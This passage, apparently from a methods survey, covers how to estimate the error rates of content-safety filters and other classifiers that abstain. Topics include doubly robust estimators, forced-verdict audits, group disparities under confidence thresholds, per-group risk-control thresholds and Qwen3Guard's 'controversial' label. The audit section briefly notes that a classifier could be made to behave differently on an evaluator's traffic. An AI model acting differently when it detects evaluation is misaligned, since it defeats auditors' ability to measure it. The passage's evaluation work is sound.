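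Hats mark estimated quantities. The first term in the brackets is the plug-in estimate, which is the predicted score and can be calculated for every input. The second term corrects this estimate using observed prediction errors. It is zero where the classifier abstained. Where the classifier gave a verdict, it is the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the estimated chance of a verdict. Setting S to 1 for a miss makes the result a miss rate.

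The method is called *doubly robust* because only one of the two models has to be right. Suppose the model of scores in language B ignores length and predicts an 8% miss rate everywhere, so the first term averages 8.0%. Among the 300 short verdicts, the model predicts 24 misses and the filter made 15. The difference is −9, or −15 after weighting by 1.67. Among the 100 long verdicts, the model predicts 8 misses and the filter made 17. The difference is +9, or +45 after weighting by 5. The weighted differences add up to +30 per 1,000, a correction of 3.0 points that brings the estimate back to 11.0%.

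Suppose instead that the model of scores is right, but the model of abstentions assigns every transcript a 40% chance of a verdict. Within each length the differences add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate, which is again 11.0%. But if both models ignore length, the −9 and the +9 get equal weights and cancel, and the estimate is the uncorrected 8.0%.

In practice both models are somewhat wrong, and Choe and colleagues show that the resulting bias is at most the product of their typical errors divided by ε. If each model is typically off by 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the bias is at most 0.05, or five percentage points. For the confidence interval to be valid, this product has to shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Each model's error can shrink fairly slowly as long as the other's shrinks fast enough to compensate, so evaluators can use flexible machine-learning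 methods for both.

If the evaluator fits a flexible score model on the same transcripts to which they then apply the formula, the model may overfit them, making both the differences between actual and predicted scores and the correction too small. *Cross-fitting* avoids this. The evaluator splits the data at random into several parts, fits both models on all parts but one, and evaluates the bracketed expression on the part left out. The evaluator repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the expression over all inputs. The standard deviation of the expression's values, divided by √n, gives the standard error.

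To compare two classifiers on the same inputs, the evaluator subtracts one classifier's bracketed expression from the other's for each input, then averages the differences. Choe and colleagues also give a wider interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results as data comes in, which would suit monitoring a live filter.

These intervals assume independent inputs, but transcripts often come in clusters, for example when one user has many conversations. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the theory of the doubly robust estimator to such data. It also warns that the estimator can be unstable when the chance of observing a response is close to zero, and suggests that weights chosen to balance the observed and full samples may be more stable. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which concerns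 missing human ratings, tests a version of the estimator that learns the weights directly, which avoids dividing by small estimated probabilities.

### How the estimators performed

Choe and colleagues tested the three estimators on their simulated classifiers A and B, which had a known difference of about 12 points in forced-choice accuracy. Each run had 2,000 inputs scattered evenly over a square, and a diagonal line separated the two classes. Classifier A used this line as its decision boundary, while classifier B used a curve. Each classifier abstained with 80% probability near its own boundary and 20% probability elsewhere, so positivity held with ε = 0.2.

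The next table shows how often a nominal 95% interval failed to contain the true forced-choice difference over 1,000 runs, with the average interval width in brackets. A valid method should fail about 5% of the time.

| Models of scores and abstentions | Plug-in | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
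| Super learner | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and the super learner here combined random forests with two other flexible methods. With either one, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value at the intended rate and were about half as wide as the inverse-weighting intervals. The plug-in intervals were very narrow and usually missed the true value.

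All three estimators failed with linear models. Abstentions were common in a band across the middle of the square and rare on both sides of it, a pattern a linear model can't represent. The scores were nonlinear too, so both models were wrong and double robustness didn't help. The doubly robust intervals did worse than the inverse-weighted ones and missed the true value in every run. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), a comparison of methods for estimating an average from incomplete data, cautions that observed data alone generally allow no strongly robust estimate for the missing cases.

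The simulation's setup also favored the method. The input had only two dimensions, and the evaluator recorded both. The evaluator also knew ε and capped the estimated abstention probabilities at the true maximum of 80%. When Choe and colleagues varied ε from 0.5 down to 0.1, the doubly robust intervals with flexible models stayed valid down to about 0.2, then began to miss the true value too often. That limit is specific to this simulation, but it suggests that a tiny chance of a verdict is not enough in samples of this size.

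Their second test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They compared pairs of abstaining classifiers on 5,000 images, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. They could see the hidden predictions, so they could check each answer.

| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, two fixed confidence thresholds | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
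| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0.000 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same random abstention rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, though the third barely does. In the first comparison, the stricter threshold reduced coverage by 20 points and raised the selective score by 0.06, so an evaluator who looked only at selective scores would have preferred one of two identical classifiers.

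However, fixed thresholds violate positivity, so there was no theoretical reason to expect the method to succeed in that first comparison. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions abstained on similar images and happened to have similar scores on those images (0.604 and 0.576). Errors in the two estimates could therefore cancel in the difference. This cancellation doesn't help someone who wants to estimate the forced-choice error of a single filter. The evaluators also built their models on the image features that the classifiers used, which an outsider testing a commercial product would often lack.

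### Does independent test data make verdicts missing at random?

Choe and colleagues prove that independent test data makes scores missing at random, but the proof holds only if the evaluator conditions on everything that the abstention used. In language B, an evaluator who recorded only the language would estimate an error rate of 8.0%, and one who also recorded length would estimate 11.0%, even though the test data is equally independent in both cases. Recording the topic or the user's age might change the estimate again.

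Metadata of this kind probably won't capture enough of what drives abstention. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. They then tried to predict the abstentions. The model's confidence in its original answer had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant reference text or any of ten numerical summaries of the question's wording. When they raised or lowered the confidence signals inside another model, Gemma 3 27B, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. So confidence appears to cause abstention as well as predict it. An evaluator who can get the classifier's confidence score should record it, because it is likely to be more useful than a long list of facts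 about the input.

The proof also relies on the input fully determining the hidden prediction. A filter built on a language model may sample a chain of reasoning, then answer or abstain depending on that chain. If a muddled chain leads both to an abstention and to what would have been a wrong answer, abstention and error are related even across runs on the same transcript. Test data that is independent of the training data doesn't prevent this. The evaluator could define the target as the average over repeated runs, but would still need to see what the abstaining runs would have answered.

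### Fixed thresholds

A filter that abstains whenever its confidence is below a cutoff always treats a given transcript the same way, so the chance of a verdict is either 0 or 1. If the evaluator conditions on the full transcript, verdicts are missing at random but positivity fails. If the evaluator conditions only on length, positivity appears to hold, since 20% of long transcripts get verdicts, but verdicts are no longer missing at random because the filter gives them only when it is confident. For a filter of this kind whose confidence tracks accuracy, 11.0% is probably still too low for language B.

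Recording more characteristics creates a milder form of this conflict. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that extra characteristics usually make the missing-at-random condition more plausible but make positivity less plausible, because they make it easier to predict which cases are missing. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, 2017) prove that a strict form of positivity limits how much the observed and missing groups can differ on average across the recorded characteristics. The limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows, and they argue that researchers tend to underestimate how strong the assumption is.

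One common check is to plot the estimated chance of an outcome separately for cases that had it and cases that didn't. *RAW* does this for conversations where a chatbot did or did not refuse, and looks for wide overlap between the two plots. An evaluator of a filter could do the same with verdicts and abstentions. Poor overlap is a clear warning, but good overlap is only weakly reassuring, since a model that uses only length will show plenty of overlap even for a filter with a rigid threshold.

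If some inputs have almost no chance of a verdict, the evaluator can exclude them and report the error rate for the rest. For example, if a classifier has a 5% error rate on short transcripts and never gives a verdict on long ones, the evaluator should report 5% for short transcripts and no estimate for long ones.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that pass difficult cases to a human, and calls the assumption of random abstention impractical for them. It instead uses regression discontinuity at the fixed cutoff for deferral. Cases just on either side of the cutoff should be nearly alike, so the gap between the model's accuracy on one side and the human's on the other estimates how much the human improves accuracy there. The evaluator has to know how the system ranked the cases and assume that neither the model's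 accuracy nor the human's jumps at the cutoff for some other reason, which data can refute but not verify.

By the same reasoning, if a filter has no human behind it, the verdicts it gives just above its confidence threshold resemble those it withholds just below. An operator could use this similarity to predict the effect of lowering the threshold slightly, but it provides no information about transcripts far below the threshold, which may be most of the 600.

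Palomba and colleagues tested the method with seven deferring systems on one synthetic and four real data sets. On the synthetic data, it behaved as expected, with the human 36 points less accurate than the model at one cutoff and 49 points more accurate at another. On the real data, many estimates were not statistically significant, which they attribute partly to small test sets.

Palomba and colleagues got much clearer results when they could see the model's predictions on the deferred cases. On a hate-speech data set where the model handled 90% of cases, humans were about 30 points more accurate than the model on the 10% it deferred. On chest X-rays, deferral gave a significant gain for male patients (up to 26 points) and a smaller, non-significant gain for female patients. The gain for female patients could still be real, so the paper's conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women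 is too strong.

### Forcing verdicts on an audit sample

If fixed thresholds are the obstacle, the evaluator can ask for some randomness in when the classifier abstains. Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the classifier that reveals its hidden prediction in at least an agreed fraction ε of the cases where it would have abstained. They think the hidden predictions alone are not enough, because evaluators also need to know when the product tends to abstain.

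They argue for compulsion because abstaining can shift responsibility away from the vendor. Their example is a US investigation of 16 incidents in which, by their account, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a related risk, that institutions could use a model's uncertainty as an excuse not to make decisions about people they would prefer not to serve.

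Audits are also needed because hidden verdicts vary widely in quality. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a question-answering system to abstain when its search results look insufficient. When the Qwen3-8B version was forced to answer the questions it had abstained on, it was right 10.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% on the questions it chose to answer. Its accuracy on forced answers ranged from 4.5% to 20.7% across seven benchmarks.

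In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's abstentions were much less concentrated on questions it would have got wrong. It answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it could not abstain. When it could, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. If its accuracy on the questions it answered in the second round was about the same in both rounds, it would have been right on roughly 60% of the questions it declined.

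*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an even higher figure, measured less directly. A model trained with a heavy penalty for wrong answers abstained on about a third of the problems in a mathematics data set, and a second model trained without that penalty solved 75.2% of those problems. An evaluator who used the hidden error rate of one of these systems to correct another's results could easily be off by 50 percentage points.

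Suppose the vendor forces verdicts on a random 20% of language B's abstentions and the filter misses 24 of the 120. Each forced verdict represents five abstentions, so the estimate is (32 + 24 × 5) / 1,000 = 15.2%, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. A 5% audit would produce only 30 forced verdicts and a margin of nearly nine points.

The vendor must also mark which verdicts are forced. Choe and colleagues don't discuss this, but it matters a great deal for evaluators with poor records. If forced verdicts are marked, the evaluator knows every weight exactly (1 for a voluntary verdict and 5 for a forced one), and verdicts are missing at random by design, regardless of what else is recorded. Otherwise, an evaluator who has recorded only the language sees 56 misses among 520 verdicts and estimates 10.8%, which is more than four points too low even though the random audit has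 satisfied positivity.

A second measure that is easy to collect can make an audit's estimate more precise without requiring more forced verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which a language model rates every item, humans rate a sample chosen with known probabilities, and a doubly robust estimator combines the two. In a filter audit, a second filter's labels could replace the language model's ratings, and forced verdicts could replace the human ratings. Because the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities, poor labels from the second filter would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimate in large samples.

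Audits have drawbacks besides the extra verdicts they require. The filter may have abstained for good reason, so an operator shouldn't act on forced verdicts in live traffic, and the vendor has to log them separately. Vendors may refuse to share them, and Palomba and colleagues note that the law may not oblige owners to release predictions their system never issued. A vendor who can recognise the evaluator's traffic could also make the classifier behave differently on it.

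A further difficulty with language models is that removing the option to abstain changes the prompt, which can change the answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, once GPT-4o could abstain, its original choice was still its favourite among the four real answers in only 82% of cases, and its preferences were less stable on the questions where it did abstain. So a forced answer is not always the one the model favoured when it abstained. The forced answer is still the right thing to measure if the operator plans to switch abstention off. When an abstention comes from a server fault or an unreadable output, there may be no underlying answer, and the natural audit is to run the input again.

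### A score that rewards withholding errors

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, propose a measure that treats hidden verdicts in the opposite way. Their *classification quality* is the share of inputs on which the classifier either gives a right verdict or withholds a wrong one:

$$Q = \frac{\text{right verdicts given} + \text{wrong verdicts withheld}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

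Choe and colleagues construct a case in which classification quality and their counterfactual score disagree. Two classifiers are perfect on half of the inputs and never abstain there. On the other half, both abstain 80% of the time, and the first is 80% accurate while the second is 60% accurate. The first has the higher counterfactual score, 0.90 against 0.80, but the second has the higher classification quality, 0.72 against 0.66, because more of the predictions it withheld were wrong.

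Classification quality is useful for judging whether an abstention rule withholds the right inputs. If the filter would have missed 78 of the 600 withheld transcripts in language B, as the stratified estimate implies, its classification quality there is (368 + 78) / 1,000, or 44.6%. Without any abstentions it would be 89%. Condessa and colleagues also define a *rejection quality*, the ratio of wrong to right verdicts among the withheld transcripts divided by the same ratio among all transcripts. For language B this is about 1.2, and random abstention would give about 1. By these measures, the filter abstains far too much and not very selectively. The counterfactual score is the better choice for an operator who expects to use the withheld verdicts, for instance when no human reviewer is available, because that operator needs those verdicts to be right.

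Condessa and colleagues assume that the evaluator can see the hidden verdicts. Choe and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can't see them may still be able to estimate classification quality, because classification quality and the counterfactual score add up to twice the share of right verdicts plus the share of abstentions, which is observable. In language B the sum is 2 × 0.368 + 0.6 = 1.336, and subtracting the estimated counterfactual score of 0.89 leaves a classification quality of 0.446. Any error in the counterfactual estimate carries over in full, so estimating classification quality requires the same two conditions or the same audit.

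## Controlled experiments: how abstention thresholds change error rates between groups

A researcher who runs the model can see the answers that a commercial filter would withhold. In the usual experiment, the model answers every test input and reports its confidence. The researcher then excludes answers whose confidence is below a threshold, as if the model had abstained. Because the excluded answers are still recorded, the researcher can calculate each group's forced-choice error rate and measure how abstention changes it.

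Raising the threshold lowers coverage. An *error-coverage curve* plots selective error against coverage, with one point per threshold, starting from the forced-choice error at full coverage. If more confident predictions are more often correct, selective error falls as coverage falls. Each source has its own curve, and a shared threshold usually produces different coverage for each source.

These experiments only cover abstention caused by low confidence, not refusals triggered by a topic or outputs that software can't read.

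### Abstaining can make the worst group worse

The main finding comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard image and text classifiers on five data sets and divided each test set into groups by true label and one other attribute. In CelebA, for example, one group is blond men. All examples in a group have the same true label, so when there are only two labels, a group's error rate is either a miss rate or a false alarm rate. They did not give the models the group labels.

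| Data set | Task | Other attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on an X-ray | Medical support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

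Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have thought abstention was working. On MultiNLI, as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's error rate fell from 35% to 25% while the next-worst group's fell from 23% to 5%, so the ratio between them rose from 1.5 to 5. On CelebA, the worst group was blond men, who made up under 1% of the training images. The model misclassified more than half of them, and its error rate on them rose with its confidence.

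Any rule that removes errors might be expected to widen the gap between groups somewhat, so Jones and colleagues built a *group-agnostic reference*. At each threshold, it keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst-performing groups. Results were similar with a second measure of confidence, based on how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

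Jones and colleagues chose data sets on which earlier work had found that models relied on shortcuts, such as classifying a bird by its background. Their results show that abstention can cause this kind of harm but are weak evidence about how often it does.

### Why the threshold has this effect

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every input with a margin between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, then

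$$\text{selective error} = \frac{F(-\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 but different means, and the threshold is 1.

| Mean margin | Forced-choice error | Selective error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |

In the last group, most of the margins are negative, so abstaining on predictions with margins near zero leaves an even larger majority of wrong answers. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and steadily worsens it otherwise. CelebA fits this pattern, but in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell. The margins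 there were skewed, with a long tail of confident errors, which the theory doesn't cover.

They also prove that if the worst group's margins are a shifted copy of everyone else's and the distribution is log-concave, as the normal is, the worst group never does better with the threshold than under the group-agnostic reference. For the first two groups above, if they are equally large, the second group's error rate would be 23.3% under the reference and is 31.8% with the threshold.

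Better confidence scores would only partly solve the problem. If a filter's confidence always equalled its true chance of being right on that input, raising the threshold could never increase the selective error in any language, but it could still increase the miss rate. Suppose the filter receives 1,000 transcripts that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, and labels them harmless with 95% confidence. It also receives 100 that each have a 70% chance of being harmful, and labels them harmful with 70% confidence. On average, it misses 50 of the 120 harmful transcripts, or 42%, and its overall error is 7.3%. With a threshold of 90%, it abstains on the second set. Its selective error falls to 5%, but its miss rate on the transcripts it still classifies rises to 100%, because it labels all of them harmless.

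Jones and colleagues had more success when they changed the training to *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The resulting models had similar accuracies across groups at full coverage. They also had similar margin distributions, although the method doesn't aim for this. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, with small gaps remaining on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data, so someone who has bought a finished filter can't use it.

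### The choice of confidence score

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on algorithmic discrimination, repeats the finding and attributes it to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. That explains why those groups get fewer verdicts, but not why their selective error would rise, since that requires the classifier to make confident mistakes.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) separated the two effects in three models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the confidence score, using either the gap between the model's ratings of its top two classes or the top rating alone.

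On Waterbirds, with thresholds set for about 80% coverage, abstaining based on the rating gap left coverage of the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the top rating instead reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall selective error by about 2 points. When the researchers pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds, changing the type of background usually changed the rating gap much more than using a different background of the same type, so the rating gap partly measured whether the bird matched its surroundings.

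The models were less accurate with simpler text descriptions. When abstention was based on the rating gap, lowering target coverage from 90% to 70% raised the worst group's error from 57.2% to 60.8% in one model and from 73.0% to 78.6% in another, although overall error fell in both. Both of the worst group's error rates started above 50%, where the theory of Jones and colleagues predicts harm. When abstention was based on the top rating, however, the worst group's error fell slightly over the same range, even though the models gave the same answers. Low accuracy in a group therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of a threshold.

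The top rating did not solve the problem in general either. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, it raised the worst context's error by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, it did no better than adding random noise to the rating gap, which also evens out coverage. On NICO++, neither score did clearly worse on the worst context than the group-agnostic reference would. This is the most important qualification to the original finding, because these groups are ordinary photographic contexts rather than combinations of label and shortcut.

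A single number for the whole error-coverage curve can hide all of this. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, looked for the best confidence score when test inputs differ from the training data, for example sketches in place of photographs. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing one hypothesis against another. It implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

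$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where p_c and p_w are the densities of inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong. Accepting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest selective error at any coverage. Nobody knows these densities, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio by comparing an input's distance to training examples the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. They then combine the result with the rating gap.

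They averaged selective error over all coverage levels, on ImageNet photographs and six altered versions. For a CLIP model, one of the family that Sahoo and colleagues tested, the combined score had an average error of 5.0%, compared with 5.7% for the rating gap alone and 8.4% for the model's top probability. For EVA, a conventionally trained model, the best combination had an error of 3.9%, compared with 4.1% for the rating gap and 5.4% for the top probability. On Amazon reviews from a changed distribution, the gain over the top probability was only 0.3 points (13.6% against 13.9%).

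Heng and Soh report no error rates by group. Their strongest existing score, the rating gap, is the one that produced the large coverage gaps on Waterbirds. A score can therefore perform excellently on average while distributing abstentions very unevenly.

### AI-text detectors on short passages

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested a rule that withholds verdicts from whole categories of input, rather than from one input at a time as a confidence threshold does. They studied three detectors of AI-generated text on passages cut to six lengths, from 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The human passages came from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, and two open models generated the machine passages. A detector gives each passage a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of human passages would be wrongly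 flagged.

A threshold chosen on long passages fails on short ones. Many detectors average a statistic over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human passages cross the line by chance. If a threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate at n₀ tokens and the average human score doesn't change with length, the rate at n tokens is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{n/n_0}\right).$$

For a threshold set at 200 tokens, this predicts 36% at 10 tokens. The measured rate was 29.4% for Binoculars, a detector that compares how two language models score a text. The rate was 1.0% for a detector based on log-likelihood, a measure of how predictable a text is under one model, because human passages score lower on average when they are short. The error can go in either direction, so an evaluator can't fix it by assuming that short inputs are always riskier.

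Janga and Zhan instead set a separate threshold for each length. They compared each new passage with human passages of the same length and flagged it only if its score ranked in roughly the top 5%. Across 300 random resplits of the documents, the mean false alarm rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for each of the 18 combinations of detector and length. The rate in an individual split was typically within about 1.7 percentage points of 5%.

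The abstention rule then excludes detectors that catch too little machine text at that length to be worth using. If the upper confidence limit on a detector's detection rate is below a chosen floor, the system answers "insufficient evidence" for every passage of that length. With a floor of 80%, it abstained everywhere, since the best detection rate was 59% (Binoculars at 200 tokens). With a floor of 50%, it gave results only for that combination, and with a floor of 30%, it gave results for all three detectors at 200 tokens. Because the rule uses the upper limit, a poor detector could pass if the validation set is small, so using the lower limit would be safer.

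The rule depends only on length, so it does not select among passages of that length, and the 5% false alarm rate still holds for the released verdicts. It releases no verdicts at other lengths, so positivity fails.

Thresholds varied by text length, but each was set using all three collections of text together. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector had an overall false alarm rate of 4.9% in one split. It flagged 13.2% of the human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from AG News, a ratio of about 16 to 1. All three floors would have suppressed these verdicts, but only because the detector caught too little machine text, since the rule includes no test of whether false alarm rates differ between collections.

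### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The doubly robust estimator and similar corrections estimate an error rate after the filter has abstained. An operator who controls the threshold can instead choose it to keep selective error below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that works for any model, however poor its confidence scores:

1. Choose a maximum selective error α and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails.
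2. List candidate thresholds. For each one, take as the null hypothesis that selective error is above α.
3. On labelled calibration data, count the verdicts and errors at each threshold. Calculate the probability of so few errors if the true rate were α. This is the p-value.
4. Keep the thresholds with small enough p-values, allowing for the number of tests. One way is to divide δ by the number of thresholds (the *Bonferroni correction*). Another is to test in a fixed order, usually strictest first, and stop at the first failure.

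With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a selective error of at most α. If none passes, the method returns no threshold. The ImageNet demonstration used 5,000 calibration images, α = 15% and δ = 10%.

The same test applies to the miss rate. In language B, the filter missed 32 of the 400 harmful transcripts on which it gave a verdict. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would miss 32 or fewer about 10.3% of the time. With α and δ both at 10%, the current threshold narrowly fails the test, even though the observed rate is 8.0%.

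### Why a pooled guarantee doesn't cover each source

The guarantee assumes that calibration and future inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and it applies to that distribution as a whole. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) describes how low error in some groups offsets high error in others, since the pooled rate weights each source by its number of verdicts.

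Suppose 90% of verdicts come from a source with 5% error and 10% from a source with 40% error. The pooled error rate is 8.5%, so a guarantee of at most 10% holds, but users in the second source face four times the guaranteed maximum. More calibration data would only make the 8.5% estimate more precise. Heavy abstention on the second source makes the problem harder to notice because it reduces that source's weight in the pooled rate.

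Even the pooled guarantee can fail when the mix of sources changes. If the second source's share of verdicts rises to 30%, the pooled error becomes 15.5%.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, observed such failures with three small language models answering multiple-choice questions. They set a single threshold for a maximum error of 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions, error exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. (It did so in 9% to 11% of trials even without a change, against an intended 5%. Part of the reason may be that their method picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the number tried.)

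### What separate thresholds cost

The direct remedy is to calibrate each source's threshold on its own data. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a threshold chosen this way has a guarantee for its own group, with no correction for the number of groups. But with ten languages and δ = 10%, each guarantee may fail one time in ten, so an operator should expect up to one failure on average. If all the guarantees must hold at once, the operator can set δ to 1% for each language.

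Abdaljalil and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of selective error that shrinks only with the number of verdicts, not the number of inputs, so low-coverage sources need the most labelled inputs. With α and δ at 10% and a single candidate threshold, a source with no errors needs 22 verdicts to pass. A source with a true error rate of 5% needs about 130 for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 8% needs about 940. If language B's true miss rate is 8% at its current coverage of 40%, that language alone needs about 2,350 labelled harmful transcripts. Requiring five languages to pass simultaneously raises the requirement from 940 verdicts to about 1,800 per language.

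Small calibration sets also make the actual false alarm rate less predictable. When Janga and Zhan set the 50-token threshold for the log-likelihood detector using 100 human passages, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 9.8% in the middle 95% of trials. With 1,500 passages, the range was 4.3% to 6.0%.

The other drawback is lower coverage. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds by question difficulty and corrected for the number of groups. For two of the models, error never exceeded 10% in 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B.

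Equal coverage is easier to arrange than equal error because an operator can set each source's threshold at the same percentile of its own confidence scores, without labels. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also mentions algorithms that learn to balance abstention across groups. But error rates can still differ when coverage is equal. In the example with normal margins, lowering the second group's threshold to match the first group's coverage of 52% raises the second group's selective error from 31.8% to 34.7%. Reducing that error to 20% would mean abstaining on more than 98% of the group's inputs. Neither kind of threshold can be set separately for harmful and harmless transcripts, because that would require knowing each transcript's true label beforehand.

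Using a separate threshold for each group can raise or lower coverage. Gurram used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, about half of them correctly, and looked for thresholds that would keep error among accepted fields below 10%. A single threshold could accept only 9% to 10% of fields. Separate thresholds for three groups, sorted by how clearly the value could be matched to the document's text, accepted 17%, because errors in the worst group no longer forced a stricter threshold on the others. On a set of forms where the model was more accurate, the single threshold accepted more fields, 28% against 15%. The advantage of separate thresholds on receipts disappeared with two weaker models.

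Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, which roughly halved the effective amount of calibration data. Adjusting for this lowered the 17% figure to 14%. When transcripts are clustered by user, an operator should likewise split calibration and test data by user and expect to need more transcripts than the binomial calculations suggest.

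## Benchmarks of content-safety filters with a third label

An operator who buys a finished filter often can't adjust its confidence threshold. Some filters instead offer a third label, and the operator decides what happens to inputs that receive it. An evaluator has to make the same decision when scoring the filter, and that decision can change which filter scores higher. Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, is a useful case because its developers published scores with the third label counted as safe and as unsafe, and later papers often compare their own filters with it.

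### Making the "controversial" label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "controversial" by context and policy, not by how sure the filter is. But the method for producing training examples of the label comes closer to measuring doubt. The Qwen Team had few examples, so it created more from disagreements between models:

1. It split its training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The "strict" model leaned towards answering "unsafe" and the "loose" model towards answering "safe".
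3. Both models labelled the second half, and examples on which they disagreed became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

(The report contradicts itself on step 2. It observes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then lists them as the recipe for the strict model.)

An example is "controversial" if changing the training mix flips its label. Such examples probably lie near the decision boundary, where a filter with a confidence threshold would often abstain. But the finished filter learns "controversial" as a separate class, which also includes clear-cut requests that some applications allow and others forbid. Only some "controversial" labels are therefore equivalent to abstentions, and the label's overall rate doesn't show what share.

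### One average from two modes

Safety benchmarks usually report the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, or one minus the miss rate. If "controversial" takes the place of abstention in the table of six counts, the scores in the two modes are

$$F1_{\text{strict}} = \frac{2(a+b)}{2(a+b)+c+d+e}, \qquad F1_{\text{loose}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c+d}.$$

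Strict mode counts the third label as correct on harmful inputs and wrong on harmless ones, and loose mode does the reverse, so neither mode matches any of the four scoring conventions. Neither formula includes f, the number of harmless inputs labelled "safe".

The next table gives F1 scores on English prompts for the largest Qwen3Guard model, which has 8 billion parameters, and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual filter with only two labels.

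| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

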